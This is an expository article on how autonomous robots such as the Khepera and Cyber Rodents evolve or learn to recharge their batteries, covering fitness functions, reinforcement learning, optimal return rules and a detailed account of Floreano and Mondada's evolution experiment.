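# Evolved and learned battery recharging in autonomous robots

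## What battery recharging asks of a robot

A mobile robot usually runs on a rechargeable battery, which it drains by driving, sensing and computing. To work for longer than one charge lasts, it has to interrupt its task, travel to a power source, recharge and return. Engineers normally program this routine into the robot, as the builders of the early recharging robots did.

In the 1990s some researchers began to ask whether robots could develop a recharging routine that nobody had programmed. In Lausanne, a wheeled robot called Khepera, 55 mm across, began returning to a charging area over ten days of artificial evolution. Researchers in Japan later built the Cyber Rodents, small robots that recharge from battery packs, to study learning and evolution together. Whether such robots look after themselves depends on what that phrase means, because the same trip to the charger can have several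 different explanations.

### The parts of the problem

To recharge, a robot must sense how much charge remains, stop working, find the charger, make contact with it, and leave again. The robot can still run out of power if it fails at just one of these steps.

Sensing the battery level is the easiest requirement, since in principle it takes one number. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, the main report on the Lausanne work, Floreano and Mondada gave Khepera's controller the battery level as one of twelve inputs. The others came from eight proximity sensors, two light sensors and a sensor that distinguished black floor from grey.

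Deciding when to recharge is hard because a robot can't work while it charges. Pfeifer and Scheier, in the textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*, illustrate the conflict with a robot that collects soda cans. If it stays at the charger too long, more cans pile up than it could clear even by spending all its free time on them, which they call an irrecoverable deficit. If it leaves the charger too early or returns too late, it runs out of energy. *Intro to RL* (2019), a set of lecture slides from Vanderbilt University, repeats a well-known example in which a trash-collecting robot must choose between entering a new room and heading back to charge. It decides based on its current charge and how quickly and easily it has found the charger before.

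To find its charger, a robot needs a signal or some kind of memory. Floreano and Mondada put a tower of small lamps over their charger. To guide the robot step by step toward the charging platform, Monash University's *autonomous epuck* used a sound beacon and a search strategy modelled on how *E. coli* bacteria forage.

The jobs also interfere with one another. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, had a robot choose between work and refuelling by multiplying each need by the strength of the matching sensor signal. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, points out that when no charger is in view, the signal and therefore the product are zero, so the robot never looks for one, however low its battery. Spier fixed this with a small constant signal that represented the assumption that a charger exists somewhere.

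Making contact with a charger and leaving it again are harder than they sound, at least with real hardware. The Robotics Club's *Autonomous Recharging* project needed electronics to detect a 12-volt contact, regulate the current, end the charge under both normal and emergency conditions, and signal to the robot that it could leave. A robot that stops to charge also needs something to start it again. In the mid-1990s Luc Steels, in Brussels, gave his robots a rule that slowed the wheels while the station supplied energy, so the robots drove off when the supply dropped.

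### Controllers, evolution and learning

A neural controller is a small artificial neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. Each unit in it multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds a constant b, and squashes the total z into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the Khepera robot, two output units controlled the speed and direction of the two wheels. An output of 0.5 stopped a wheel, and outputs of 0 and 1 drove it at full speed in opposite directions. The network recomputed its outputs about every 350 milliseconds. Some units also received their own group's previous activity as input, so the same sensor readings could lead to different movements depending on what had happened before.

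As an example with invented weights, a unit that speeds up the robot's right wheel has a weight of 4 on the left light sensor and −8 on the battery reading. In bright light with a full battery, its output is 0.02 and it has almost no effect. In the same light with the battery at a tenth of its charge, its output is 0.96 and the robot turns left, towards the lamp over the charger.

An evolutionary procedure finds a network's weights by repeated trial, selection and variation. It writes all the weights as one string of numbers and starts with a population of random strings, 100 of them in the Khepera recharging experiment. Each string controls the robot for a short trial, during which the weights stay fixed and a fitness function defined by the experimenters adds up points. The procedure gives high-scoring strings more copies in the next generation. It pairs the copies at random, swaps the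 tail ends of some pairs, and adds small random amounts to some of the numbers. It then tests the new strings in the same way.

If a robot's score is the distance it covers before its battery runs out, a controller that happens to cross the charger once may score twice as high. The next generation then contains more copies of that controller, and some of their variants cross the charger more often.

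Floreano and Mondada note in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a later review of their experiments, that the score might record only whether a robot has reached a target location. Methods that correct each movement need far more information from the designer.

Reinforcement learning takes place within the life of one robot. The learner tries actions, receives a reward signal, and adjusts its choices so as to collect more reward over time. One common method keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward for taking action a in situation s, and corrects it after every step:

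Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the correction, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less.

In the textbook example, from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, a robot with a high or low battery can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. Its reward is the number of cans it collects. Recharging collects no cans, so the Q value of recharging comes entirely from the searching that a full battery makes possible afterwards.

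Learning to recharge by trial and error is risky. Wawerla considers both genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning unsuitable within the lifetime of a single robot, because a mistake can leave the robot without energy and because it has to experience low charge to learn about it. Evolution across many trials still involves such failures, but each one is expendable. The Khepera run tested 100 controllers in each of 240 generations, a total of 24,000 trials, many of which ended in a flat battery.

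### The simulated battery

The Khepera robot's battery lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, so Floreano and Mondada estimated that a complete evolutionary run on real batteries would take about six years. They instead used a simulated battery, a number in software that falls as the robot acts and ends the trial when it reaches zero. Theirs fell by a fixed amount per step, and a full charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. It returned to full instantly when the robot drove onto a black patch of floor. With the simulated battery, the run took ten days.

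An instant refill provides this saving, but it removes the need for the robot to make contact with a charger and decide how long to stay. The hardware charger they describe would have taken over some of the same work by gripping the robot, disconnecting its neural network, charging the battery, then reconnecting the network and letting go. The robot still had to evolve sensing, timing, and the ability to find the charging place and drive off it.

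During these experiments, the Khepera drew its actual power through a cable. Pfeifer and Scheier say that a robot running off a power cable is not self-sufficient, and by that standard the evolved Khepera was not, though its controller might have kept it supplied if the battery had been real. The simulated battery let experimenters set the charge to any value at any moment, which makes some of the tests below much easier to run.

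### Self-sufficiency and autonomy

People use "autonomous" for both a robot that supplies its own energy and a robot that nobody steers. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no commonly accepted definition in artificial life or cognitive science, and noted that engineers often use the word to mean self-sufficiency. Ieropoulos's working definition, for example, requires an autonomous robot to draw enough energy from its environment for tasks that need more than it had at the start of the mission.

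David McFarland, who came to robotics from the study of animal behaviour, distinguished self-sufficiency, which concerns supply, from autonomy, which concerns control. In Wawerla's wording, a self-sufficient agent meets its demand for all essential resources at every moment, over an extended period, in a given environment. The environment matters a great deal. A solar-powered robot in the Arctic summer, for example, is self-sufficient without any sophisticated behaviour. McFarland's 1994 formulation of autonomy, which Wawerla quotes, requires motivation and cognition organized so that "an outside agent cannot obtain sufficient knowledge to control the autonomous agent".

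A machine can be self-sufficient with very little autonomy. The Mars Exploration Rovers collected their own solar energy but moved only when controllers in Pasadena told them to. Autonomy is harder to achieve without self-sufficiency, because a person who supplies a robot's energy can also withhold it, and so has some control over the robot.

Pfeifer and Scheier treat autonomy as a matter of degree and as relative to another party. The less A knows about B's internal state, the less A can control B, and the more autonomous B is with respect to A. They conclude that learning and evolution both make a robot more autonomous, because the designer then knows less about why it does what it does. This definition seems too lenient, since an evolved controller gains some autonomy just by being hard to understand. The recharging experiments are mainly about self-sufficiency.

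### Where the drive to recharge comes from

When a robot heads for its charger, one can ask what put that tendency there, and the studies of recharging offer three answers.

A designer may decide in advance that taking in supplies, such as battery charge, is good. In a lecture note from the University of Auckland, a learning robot receives a reward of +100 for any action that connects it to the charger and 0 for everything else. Cos, Canamero and colleagues (2013) built in something closer to hunger by letting an artificial agent's internal state determine how much a reward was worth to it.

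Alternatively, the tendency to recharge may be a sub-goal that arises because charging raises some other score. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot is an example from reinforcement learning. The idea is older than both robots like Khepera and reinforcement learning in its present form. In the early 1960s, the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot, the Fungus Eater, that mines uranium ore on a distant planet and lives on fungi. Toda argued that ore has an absolute utility and fungus only an "induced" one, since fungus is valuable for the ore it lets the robot mine.

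Floreano and Mondada also describe recharging in Khepera as a self-selected goal, because their fitness function rewarded moving fast and keeping away from walls and did not include the charger. This description is somewhat overstated. They also ended each trial when the battery reached zero charge and let points accumulate step by step, so a robot that lived longer could earn a higher score. They therefore rewarded charging indirectly, but left open whether and how a controller would exploit this.

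A controller can have a "sub-goal" without containing anything like an aim. McFarland's later book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* allowed for "goal-seeking" systems, which work towards a goal without representing it internally, according to a review quoted in the blog post *Guilty Robots* (Man Without Qualities, 2009).

The remaining possibility is that selection produces the drive to recharge, which happens when evolution works on the reward signal and leaves the behavior to learning. Researchers in OIST's *Adaptive Systems Group*, the Okinawa laboratory behind the Cyber Rodents, report that reward functions favoring survival and reproduction can emerge through embodied evolution, in which a group of robots pass controller parameters to one another as they operate. A robot that inherits such a reward function learns to seek energy because getting it is rewarding, whether or not a given trip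 leads to offspring. Floreano and Mondada suggested going further in their own set-up by dropping the fitness function and reproducing the controllers that live longest, so that charging would serve only survival.

### Five tests of self-maintenance

A robot driving to its charger looks much the same from the outside whichever of these explanations is true. Claims about self-maintenance also range from the weak claim that a robot reaches its charger to the stronger claim that it would go there regardless. Five tests, ordered roughly by how demanding they are, distinguish these claims.

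| Test | An observation that passes | An observation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the charger | From most starting points the robot gets to the charging area before its charge hits zero | It gets there from a few favorable starts and runs flat from the rest |
| Returning because charge is low | From the same spot and heading, it drives to the charger on a low battery and elsewhere on a full one | It drives the same loop at any charge level, and the loop happens to cross the charger |
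| Allowing for distance | It sets off with more charge in hand from the far corner than from close by | It turns back at the same battery reading everywhere, and runs flat on the long trips |
| Coping with a changed arena | Experimenters move the charger along with whatever marks it, and the robot reaches the new place without further training | It drives to the old place and runs flat there |
| Seeking charge when it no longer serves the training score | Trips to the charger now cost points, training continues, and the robot still makes them when its battery is low | The trips disappear once they stop paying |

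A robot can be self-sufficient without responding to its battery level. In a small arena, for example, a robot that circles along the walls and crosses the charger on every lap will never run flat. To show that a robot's return to the charger depends on its battery level, an experimenter has to change the charge and hold everything else fixed, which is easy with a simulated battery.

Responding to low charge and allowing for distance from the charger are separate demands. A robot that returns at a fixed threshold, such as 20 percent charge, meets only the first. Such a threshold may be adequate where every point is within easy reach of the charger, so an arena that the robot can cross on a fraction of one charge is a poor test of whether it allows for distance.

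How to judge a robot in a changed arena depends on what changed. If the lamp moves but the charger doesn't, the robot loses its only distant cue, and few animals would cope well with that either. Moving both together is a fairer test. It also matters whether the same controller copes or its descendants do after more rounds of evolution, since the latter is re-adaptation.

The last test is the hardest to run properly. An evolved controller with fixed weights has no access to its score, so it will behave exactly as before after scoring stops, and its continued charging trips are no evidence of a drive. The test is informative only if selection or learning continues under the new score. Even then, an inherited drive would presumably fade after enough generations in which it lowered the score, but experimenters can compare how long the charging lasts. A learned sub-goal should disappear as soon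 as the learner has revised its estimates, while an inherited reward for charging should keep the individual robot returning to the charger for its whole life.

A robot that passes this test is not necessarily more useful to its owner. Wawerla acknowledges that a working robot may do better to skip refuelling and spend the energy on the job, depending on what its value system rewards, so a robot that always went back to charge would sometimes do its job worse.

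## When theory says a robot should return to charge

When a robot should recharge, and how much working time it should give up to do so, depends partly on its battery and partly on what it is meant to use the charge for.

### The energy budget

Khepera's real battery runs the robot for 40 minutes and takes 30 minutes to charge. With that battery and charger, no controller, evolved or programmed, can keep the robot working for more than 40 minutes in every 70, or 57 percent of the time.

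Travel lowers the working share further. If the robot works two minutes' drive from the charger, the round trip takes four minutes of each charge, and the working share falls to 36/70, or 51 percent. If the robot returns with half its charge left, it needs only 15 minutes on the charger, assuming the battery fills at a steady rate, so charging takes up the same proportion of the cycle. But the four minutes of driving now come out of a 20-minute outing, and the working share drops to 16/35, or 46 percent. Returning early lowers the working share because of the extra driving, so it makes almost no difference when the charger is right beside the work.

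An instant refill, like the one Khepera's simulated battery received, eliminates the 30 minutes of charging, so the robot in this example would work 36 of every 40 minutes, or 90 percent of the time. Evolution with such a battery selects only weakly for controllers that limit how often they recharge.

Robots that share a charger are also limited by its available time. Each Khepera would occupy the charger for 30 minutes out of 70, so two would fill 86 percent of its time and a third would not fit. *The Autonomous Recharging Problem* treats recharging as a problem of planning when, where and how to recharge a whole team, which rules for a single robot don't cover. Sharing is less of a problem when charging is fast. Wawerla describes robots that worked eight times as long as they charged and shared a station without communicating, by charging whenever they found it free.

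### Leaving with just enough charge

The basic rule for a single robot is to leave when the remaining charge covers the trip to the charger, plus a margin for error:

leave when e ≤ c · d + m

The remaining charge is e, the distance to the charger in steps is d, the charge used per step is c, and the margin is m. A robot that leaves after this threshold runs out of charge on the way, while one that leaves earlier makes the same trip after doing less work. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, reach the same threshold for work that loses value with time, because leaving early postpones work that is worth more now.

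Khepera's simulated battery lasted 50 steps, so a robot with that battery needs 24 percent of a full charge to get back from 12 steps away. The table compares two fixed thresholds with the distance rule, using a margin of two steps.

| Distance to charger | Leaves at 10% (5 steps left) | Leaves at 30% (15 steps left) | Leaves with the trip plus 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | Arrives with 2 steps left | Arrives with 12 left | Leaves at 10%, arrives with 2 left |
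| 12 steps | Stops 7 steps short | Arrives with 3 left | Leaves at 28%, arrives with 2 left |
| 20 steps | Stops 15 steps short | Stops 5 steps short | Leaves at 44%, arrives with 2 left |

The 30 percent threshold wastes a little time when the robot is close to the charger. If the robot works three steps away and refills instantly, leaving at 30 percent lets it work 32 of every 38 steps, or 84 percent of the time. Leaving at 10 percent lets it work 42 of every 48, or 88 percent. Because leaving too late would end this robot's work altogether, it is sensible to give up a few percent of its output for a safety margin.

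The right margin depends on how much the trip varies. In Wawerla and Vaughan's simulations, a drive of about 85 seconds varied by up to 6 seconds, and they had to give the robot a little spare energy to keep it from running out. The same 7 percent variation would add one step to a 12-step trip. Khepera's evolved controller typically brought it back with energy left for about five more steps.

A robot that works at a series of sites has to plan one move ahead. Wawerla's "adaptive threshold" adds the distance to the next site to the distance from there to the charger, and sends the robot to charge first if the battery cannot cover both.

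The distance rule assumes that the robot knows how far away the charger is and how much energy the drive will use. A robot without a map has to infer the distance from something like the brightness of a lamp. If it can't, its only safe policy is a fixed threshold set for the farthest point it might reach. In the table, that threshold would be at least 40 percent, and a robot three steps from the charger wouldn't need most of that charge to get back.

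### Work and refuelling as a cycle

The return rule covers a single trip. McFarland and Spier looked at many trips, using what they called a basic cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. Wawerla explains their idea as a path on a graph with the robot's charge on one axis and the money it earns for its owner on the other. Working earns money and uses charge. Searching for fuel uses charge and earns nothing. Refuelling restores the charge, and costs money if the fuel isn't free.

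The path need not end where it began, since a robot that makes a profit starts each cycle richer. A robot that drifts toward an empty battery or runs down its money over successive cycles cannot keep going. Suppose a Khepera works for 36 minutes per cycle, drives for 4 and charges for 30. It earns one coin per minute of work and pays half a coin per minute of charging, so it gains 21 coins a cycle. If the owner also deducts 0.6 coins a minute for upkeep, the robot loses 21 coins a cycle, even though it fully recharges its battery each time. Pfeifer and Scheier's irrecoverable deficit is the same kind of drift, with uncollected soda cans in place of lost coins.

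Wawerla criticizes the basic cycle for including the journey from work to fuel but not the journey back. The robot earns nothing on the way back either, so his own model adds that journey as a fourth stage. He also considers the cycle a description of behavior, which does not by itself determine what a robot should do next.

To decide when a robot should return to charge, McFarland and Spier used their rule of multiplying need by sensor signal. The rule goes back to a 1976 analysis by Sibly and McFarland, who assumed that the harm from a shortage grows with the square of its size. Under that assumption, a robot gains most by working on the need with the largest product of three quantities: the deficit, the availability of what would reduce it, and how fast the robot can take that in. McFarland and Spier merged the last two into one sensor signal, or "cue".

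Because the product rule multiplies each need by the strength of its signal, a robot far from the charger, where the signal is weak, needs a larger energy deficit before it sets off. In an invented example, the need for work multiplied by its signal is 0.30. Close to the charger, with an energy signal of 0.9, the robot goes to charge once a third of its battery is gone. Twelve steps away, with a signal of 0.35, it waits until 86 percent is gone, which leaves 7 steps of charge for a 12-step trip. The product rule can therefore make a robot leave later when it is far away, although the return rule requires it to leave earlier.

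The product rule usefully makes the robot top up when the charger is close. In simulations that varied sensor range and resource layout, Spier and McFarland found only one rival strategy that beat it, and only in one environment. From their graphs, Wawerla judged that this rival generally did about as well as the product rule, and that always going to the closest resource did remarkably well for such a simple strategy. The closest-resource strategy ignores the robot's deficits, so the environments probably did not penalize bad timing heavily.

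### Charging where the rate is best

Topping up when the charger is close can make sense, but a robot needs a way to decide when the detour is worth it. Wawerla, in work begun with Richard Vaughan, took one from the study of foraging animals. Rate-maximizing foraging theory predicts that an animal choosing between foods will pick the one that yields the most net energy per unit of time, including the time needed to find and handle it. Wawerla applied this to robots by treating charging opportunities as the foods.

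His robot has to visit a long series of work sites in a fixed order, with one charging station somewhere among them. Between any two sites it can drive straight on or go by way of the station. Leaving out the robot's solar cells, which served as a backup, the net rate at which a detour supplies energy is

R = (I_c · T_c − I_d · T_d) / (T_c + T_d)

where I_c is the charging current, T_c the time spent charging, I_d the current that driving uses and T_d the extra driving time. The robot works out R for the present stretch and for every later stretch that it can reach on its remaining charge. It charges now if the present stretch gives the highest rate, and otherwise drives on to the next site and calculates again.

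Suppose a battery holds 100 units, the charger adds 3 a second, and driving uses 1 a second. If the robot makes a 5-second detour to charge now and arrives with 60 units missing, charging takes 20 seconds and R, the net energy gained per second, is (60 − 5)/25, or 2.2. If it waits and arrives with 90 units missing after a 30-second detour, charging takes 30 seconds and R is only (90 − 30)/60, or 1.0. The robot should charge now, although it would arrive with 40 units left and might keep going under a threshold rule. If only 6 units were missing, the same 5-second detour would give an R of 0.14, and stopping would waste time.

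Wawerla compared the method with the best possible plan, found by trying every combination, in 83,300 simulated runs with 20 work sites each. On average, the rate method took 0.6 percent longer than the best plan, the adaptive threshold 12.8 percent longer, and a fixed threshold set for the most distant site 47.5 percent longer. The number of possible plans doubles with each added site, so for 1,000 sites he could compare only the three practical methods, and the rate method again did much better than the other two. When the real cost of driving differed from the robot's estimates by as much as 70 percent, the rate method still took only 1.6 percent longer than the best plan on average.

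These results come from simulations of a robot that, if its battery runs out between sites, can stop, unfold its solar cells and wait until it has enough energy to go on. Bad timing therefore only delays it, but would strand a robot without solar cells. Such a robot would need the return rule as a hard limit, and could use the rate method only to decide whether to charge earlier. The method also requires the positions of the charger and all the sites within one charge, so it is a more suitable benchmark for a surveying robot with a map than for a Khepera with a light sensor.

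### When some of the work can't wait

Maximizing the rate of work doesn't account for when the work gets done. For a rescue robot, an hour of digging today is worth more than an hour tomorrow. Wawerla and Vaughan model this by multiplying the value of work by a factor β, slightly below 1, for every second that passes.

With this change, charging fully is no longer always best. Each extra minute on the charger allows more work later but delays all of it. In the main example, β is 0.9997, so the value of work halves about every 38 minutes. The simulated robot draws 2 amps from the charger and has a 2.8 amp-hour battery, which would take 84 minutes to fill. For a robot that works and recharges indefinitely, the best charging time was 1,219 seconds in the model, about a quarter of a full charge, and 1,170 seconds in the simulation. A robot with only one job to do should charge for longer, about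 48 minutes, because it has no later cycles to delay.

A more surprising result is that some robots should not go back at all. Let R₀ be the value of the first spell of work and T the length of a full cycle. A robot that keeps returning earns

R₀ + β^T · R₀ + β^(2T) · R₀ + … = R₀ / (1 − β^T)

A robot that works until its battery is empty earns R₀ plus the reward for the work it does with the energy it would have spent driving back. In Wawerla and Vaughan's example, that energy allows about 42 more seconds of work. In their model, working until the battery is empty is the better choice when the discount factor β is below 0.9979, the value at which the value of work halves every five and a half minutes. In their simulations, the better choice changed at roughly the same β.

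The calculation leaves out the price of the robot. Wawerla and Vaughan say that reward matters to a robot and its owner but lifespan does not, which they see as a key difference between robots and animals. An owner who has to buy a replacement would add its price to the cost of running flat, and the switch would then come at a much steeper loss of value, if at all. The model also assumes steady rates of energy use and charging, but a real battery's charging rate can vary with its temperature, its chemistry and how full it is.

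### Rewarding a full battery

In all of these theories charge is useful only for the work it makes possible. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, in a 2014 theory of how animals learn, made the body's internal condition the source of reward, and researchers have since trained artificial agents in the same way. Their theory measures how far each internal quantity h, such as body temperature or stored energy, lies from its ideal level h*, called the set point. It combines these distances into a single number, the drive D:

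D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive grows with distance from the set point. The reward for any action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose battery charge is the only variable in the drive, h is the fraction of charge left, the set point is a full battery, and n = 2m. The drive is then (1 − h)², which is 0.01 at 90 percent charge and 0.64 at 20 percent. A trip to the charger that ends with a full battery earns a total reward equal to the drive at the start of the trip.

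The example of a robot five steps from its charger, with a 50-step battery that refills instantly, shows how this differs from two other rewards. The first gives a fixed reward each time the robot connects to the charger, like the +100 in the Auckland lecture note. The second gives one point per step of work and ends permanently when the battery is empty. To simplify the arithmetic, the robot may recharge only once.

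| Reward scheme | Gain from charging at 90% | Gain from charging at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward for connecting | 1 | 1 |
| One point per step of work until death | 45 − 45 = 0 | 45 − 10 = 35 |
| Fall in drive | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The fixed reward does not depend on how much the robot needs to charge. Worse, a robot can collect it repeatedly by rolling off the charger and straight back on. The homeostatic reward removes this incentive because a robot that rolls off until its battery reaches 90 percent loses 0.01 in reward, and recharging only restores that 0.01.

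The work reward also makes charging most valuable when the battery is low, but the benefit comes only later. A learner that gives little weight to later reward may therefore never learn to charge and instead work until its battery runs out, like the robots with urgent jobs. With the homeostatic reward, the benefit comes as soon as the battery fills.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that a learner that maximizes this reward also keeps its drive as low as possible over time, provided it discounts the future. With a discount factor γ below 1, the rewards add up to

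D₀ − (1 − γ) · (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The starting drive is fixed, so the robot can do better only by keeping the later ones small. For a robot whose only internal quantity is its battery, the best policy is to drive to the charger and stay there.

To get the robot to leave the charger, a designer has to add a second quantity that falls when the robot doesn't work. If the drive is the sum of the two squared deficits, reducing a deficit d by a small amount k lowers the drive by about 2dk. A robot that always takes the larger immediate reward therefore compares deficit times speed of intake, which is Sibly and McFarland's rule again. A learner that looks further ahead can also allow for the distance to the charger, but it will still tend to return earlier than the return rule recommends, because the drive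 penalizes a half-empty battery in itself. Going back at 60 percent charge would be a waste of time under the return rule, even though it would be good behavior as measured by the drive.

The formula also has no special term for death. The drive is 0.98 at 1 percent charge and 1 at zero, so the last step before the robot stops for good raises the drive hardly more than the step before it. A robot that dies loses the chance to earn reward by recharging, but that loss will barely affect a learner that discounts heavily unless the designer adds a penalty for running flat.

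## The Khepera experiment in which recharging evolved

Floreano and Mondada left the charger out of Khepera's fitness function to test their idea that a behavior as complex as returning to a charger could arise if they changed the robot's body and surroundings instead.

Floreano had already evolved simulated agents that returned to a nest to eat the food they had found, although their score counted only the food. For the recharging experiment, he and Mondada used a real robot throughout because they doubted that a simulation could reproduce friction, wear, changing light and sensor noise. Floreano describes the work in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* as the first in which evolution ran entirely on a physical mobile robot without human intervention.

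### A score that produced circles

The recharging experiment grew out of a simpler one in a corridor. The Khepera drove around a looped track about 80 by 50 cm, with walls 8 to 12 cm apart, and earned points at every step according to the formula

V · (1 − √Δv) · (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, so it is zero when the robot drives straight. The variable i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three lie between 0 and 1, so a robot scores highest by driving fast, straight and well away from the walls. Within 100 generations, the best controllers drove smooth laps without touching anything.

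The first version of this score, V · (1 − i), had no term for driving straight. Mondada and Floreano (1995) report in *Evolution of neural control structures* that it produced robots that drove in circles slightly smaller than the widest space available. Circling scored well because it kept the wheels turning fast and the sensor readings low. This was not what they wanted, so they added the middle term to penalize turning, and tried several variations before settling on the square root.

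For the recharging experiment, Floreano and Mondada removed the middle term from the fitness score. They reasoned that animals have needs they must satisfy to survive, and that the earlier score had substituted for such needs because the Khepera had none. A battery that could run out would give the robot a need, and they hoped a simple score would then be enough.

### The arena and the network

The new arena measured 40 by 45 cm and had light-blue polystyrene walls and a grey paper floor. Floreano and Mondada painted a sector of one corner black as the charging area. It had a radius of about 8 cm and covered roughly 3 percent of the floor. A tower 25 cm high stood above it, with 15 small lamps pointing into the arena, and the room had no other light.

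Mondada and Floreano mention a top speed of 8 cm per second, or about 3 cm per 380-millisecond step. At that speed, a full charge of 50 steps carries the robot about 150 cm, or three to four times across the arena. The farthest corner is about 48 cm from the charger, so the trip back takes 16 steps, or about a third of a full charge. The arena was therefore large enough for distance to matter, though a robot that always turned back at 40 percent charge could have reached the charger from anywhere in it.

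The controller's twelve inputs fed five hidden units, which fed the two output units that drove the wheels. Each hidden unit also received the previous activity of all five. The network had 60 weights from inputs to hidden units, 25 among the hidden units and 10 from hidden units to outputs. With a constant for each of the seven hidden and output units, this gave 102 numbers, which formed the string that evolved.

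All 102 numbers started at random values between −0.5 and 0.5. With weights this small, the output units stay fairly close to 0.5, the value that stops a wheel, so a typical robot in the first generation would have moved at around a fifth of full speed. Larger weights had to evolve before a robot could score well, even by driving in circles, and the experimenters set no limit on their size.

### Ten days on one robot

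The 100 controllers in each generation took turns in the same robot. Each had one life, which ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps. Between lives the robot moved at random for five seconds, which kept a controller from starting wherever the previous one had got stuck.

In each generation, about one in ten pairs of copied strings swapped tail ends, and each number in a string had a 20 percent chance of changing by up to 0.5 in either direction. A copy therefore differed from its parent in about 20 of its 102 numbers. Practically no controller, however good, passed into the next generation unchanged, so a behavior could last only if it survived small changes to many weights at once.

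A generation took about 45 minutes at first, and longer as more robots found the charging area and lived past their first charge. Over the ten days, generations averaged an hour, which implies an average life of about 75 steps, 1.5 times as long as one charge allows.

Mondada and Floreano say that a run on real batteries would have taken more than 270 times longer, which comes to over seven years rather than the six estimated in the 1996 paper.

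During the run, Floreano and Mondada watched from a workstation and entered the room only to replace burnt-out lamps. The light was the only cue the robot could use to find the charger from a distance.

The average and best scores both rose steadily over the 240 generations. According to Mondada and Floreano, the lifespan of the best robots reached the limit of 150 steps after about 150 generations. In the last 90 generations, the best robots also spent less time on the charging area. The robots thus seem to have evolved to stay alive first and to charge efficiently later.

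These curves are a rough guide, because each controller had only one life and started in a different place. A mediocre controller that started beside the charger could outscore a better one that started in the far corner, and the best score of a generation is the highest of 100 such results. Floreano and Mondada judged that the curves did not support more precise conclusions, and then tested the best controller of the last generation in detail.

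### Why a charger that earns nothing still pays

The robot earned V · (1 − i) at each step away from the charging area and nothing at each step on it. At the end of the robot's life, the experimenters divided the total by 150. Floreano and Mondada later found that excluding the charging area hardly mattered, because it lies in a corner, where the formula gives values close to zero anyway.

A robot that never recharges lives for 50 steps. Even if it earned the full point at every step, it would score only 50/150, or 0.33, so any robot that scored above 0.33 must have recharged at least once. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the highest score a robot could reach in practice, given its speed and the arena, was 0.7.

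The limit of 150 steps amounts to 57 seconds. Floreano and Keller (2010) point out in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* that two recharges are enough to last that long. The table compares some simple strategies, assuming that a robot earns a full point for every step off the charger, spends five steps there per visit, and keeps a full battery until it drives off.

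| Strategy | Steps that earn points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spins in the open until the battery is empty | 50 | 0.33 |
| Reaches the charger after 45 steps and stays there | 45 | 0.30 |
| Recharges once, then runs flat | 95 | 0.63 |
| Crosses the charger on every 25-step lap, at any charge | 120 | 0.80 |
| Recharges only when five steps of charge remain | 140 | 0.93 |

Real scores are lower because no robot always drives at full speed and clear of the walls, but the ranking should be much the same. Crossing the charger on a fixed lap raises the score by 0.47 over never charging. Going there only when the battery is low adds another 0.13.

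Selection for reaching the charger was therefore much stronger than selection for returning in response to low charge. Only tests of the evolved controller, not a high score, can provide evidence that the robot's return depends on its charge.

### What the best controller did

For the tests, Floreano and Mondada fitted the robot with a small "helmet" that picked up laser signals and computed the robot's position at every step. The controller did not receive the position data. They also recorded the battery level, the sensor readings, and the activity of every unit in the network.

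When Mondada and Floreano started the robot on the charging area, it left at once and drove across the arena in long, nearly straight lines at close to full speed, turning right whenever it came to a wall. It usually made three or four turns before heading for the charger, where it turned in place and left again. By their figures, it spent about 90 percent of its time outside the charging area.

The robot drove mostly backward, with its two rear sensors leading. In the corridor, robots that drove backward got stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population. Backward driving apparently worked well enough in a plain rectangle, which had flat walls and only four corners.

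The reports differ on how much charge the robot had left when it returned. Floreano and Mondada's 1996 paper gives a battery level of about 0.1, or five steps, and Floreano and Keller repeat that figure. Floreano and Mondada's later review gives two or three steps, and Floreano's paper on re-adaptation gives about 2 percent, or one step. These figures amount to between 0.4 and 2 seconds of charge. The papers don't explain the difference, which may come from different trips or from different controllers among the best ones.

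The most direct evidence that the robot's return depended on its battery level comes from a test in which the level was set by hand. The robot started from each of four evenly spaced positions, all the same distance from the charging area, once with a full battery and once with a level of 0.12, enough for at most six steps. It avoided the charging area when the battery was full and drove straight toward it when the battery was low.

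This test doesn't show that the robot allowed for distance, because the four positions were equally far from the charger and six steps carry the robot only about 18 cm. The evidence on distance is less direct. Mondada and Floreano report that the robot changed its behavior at different battery levels depending on its location, and Floreano and Mondada judged that it began to steer toward the charger at about a third of full charge, roughly what it needs to get there from the far corner.

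The robot regularly reached the charger with little charge left, which also suggests that it took distance into account, since turning back at a fixed battery level would leave more charge after short trips. But most of its trips started from the charger, and trips of three or four wall turns may have taken similar amounts of time, so a fixed threshold could have produced the same pattern. Settling this would have required placing the robot at several distances with the same battery level, or recording the level at which it turned back from each distance.

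Floreano and Mondada started the robot from many positions, facing in different directions, and it missed the charging area from a few of these combinations. It usually missed by a few millimeters, and at most by 3 cm. The robot could reach the charger from the same places if it was already moving when it passed through them, because its hidden units then carried activity from earlier steps. Based on their recordings of the hidden units, Floreano and Mondada suggest that the failures might reflect an unfinished internal map of the arena. The score was still rising when they stopped the run.

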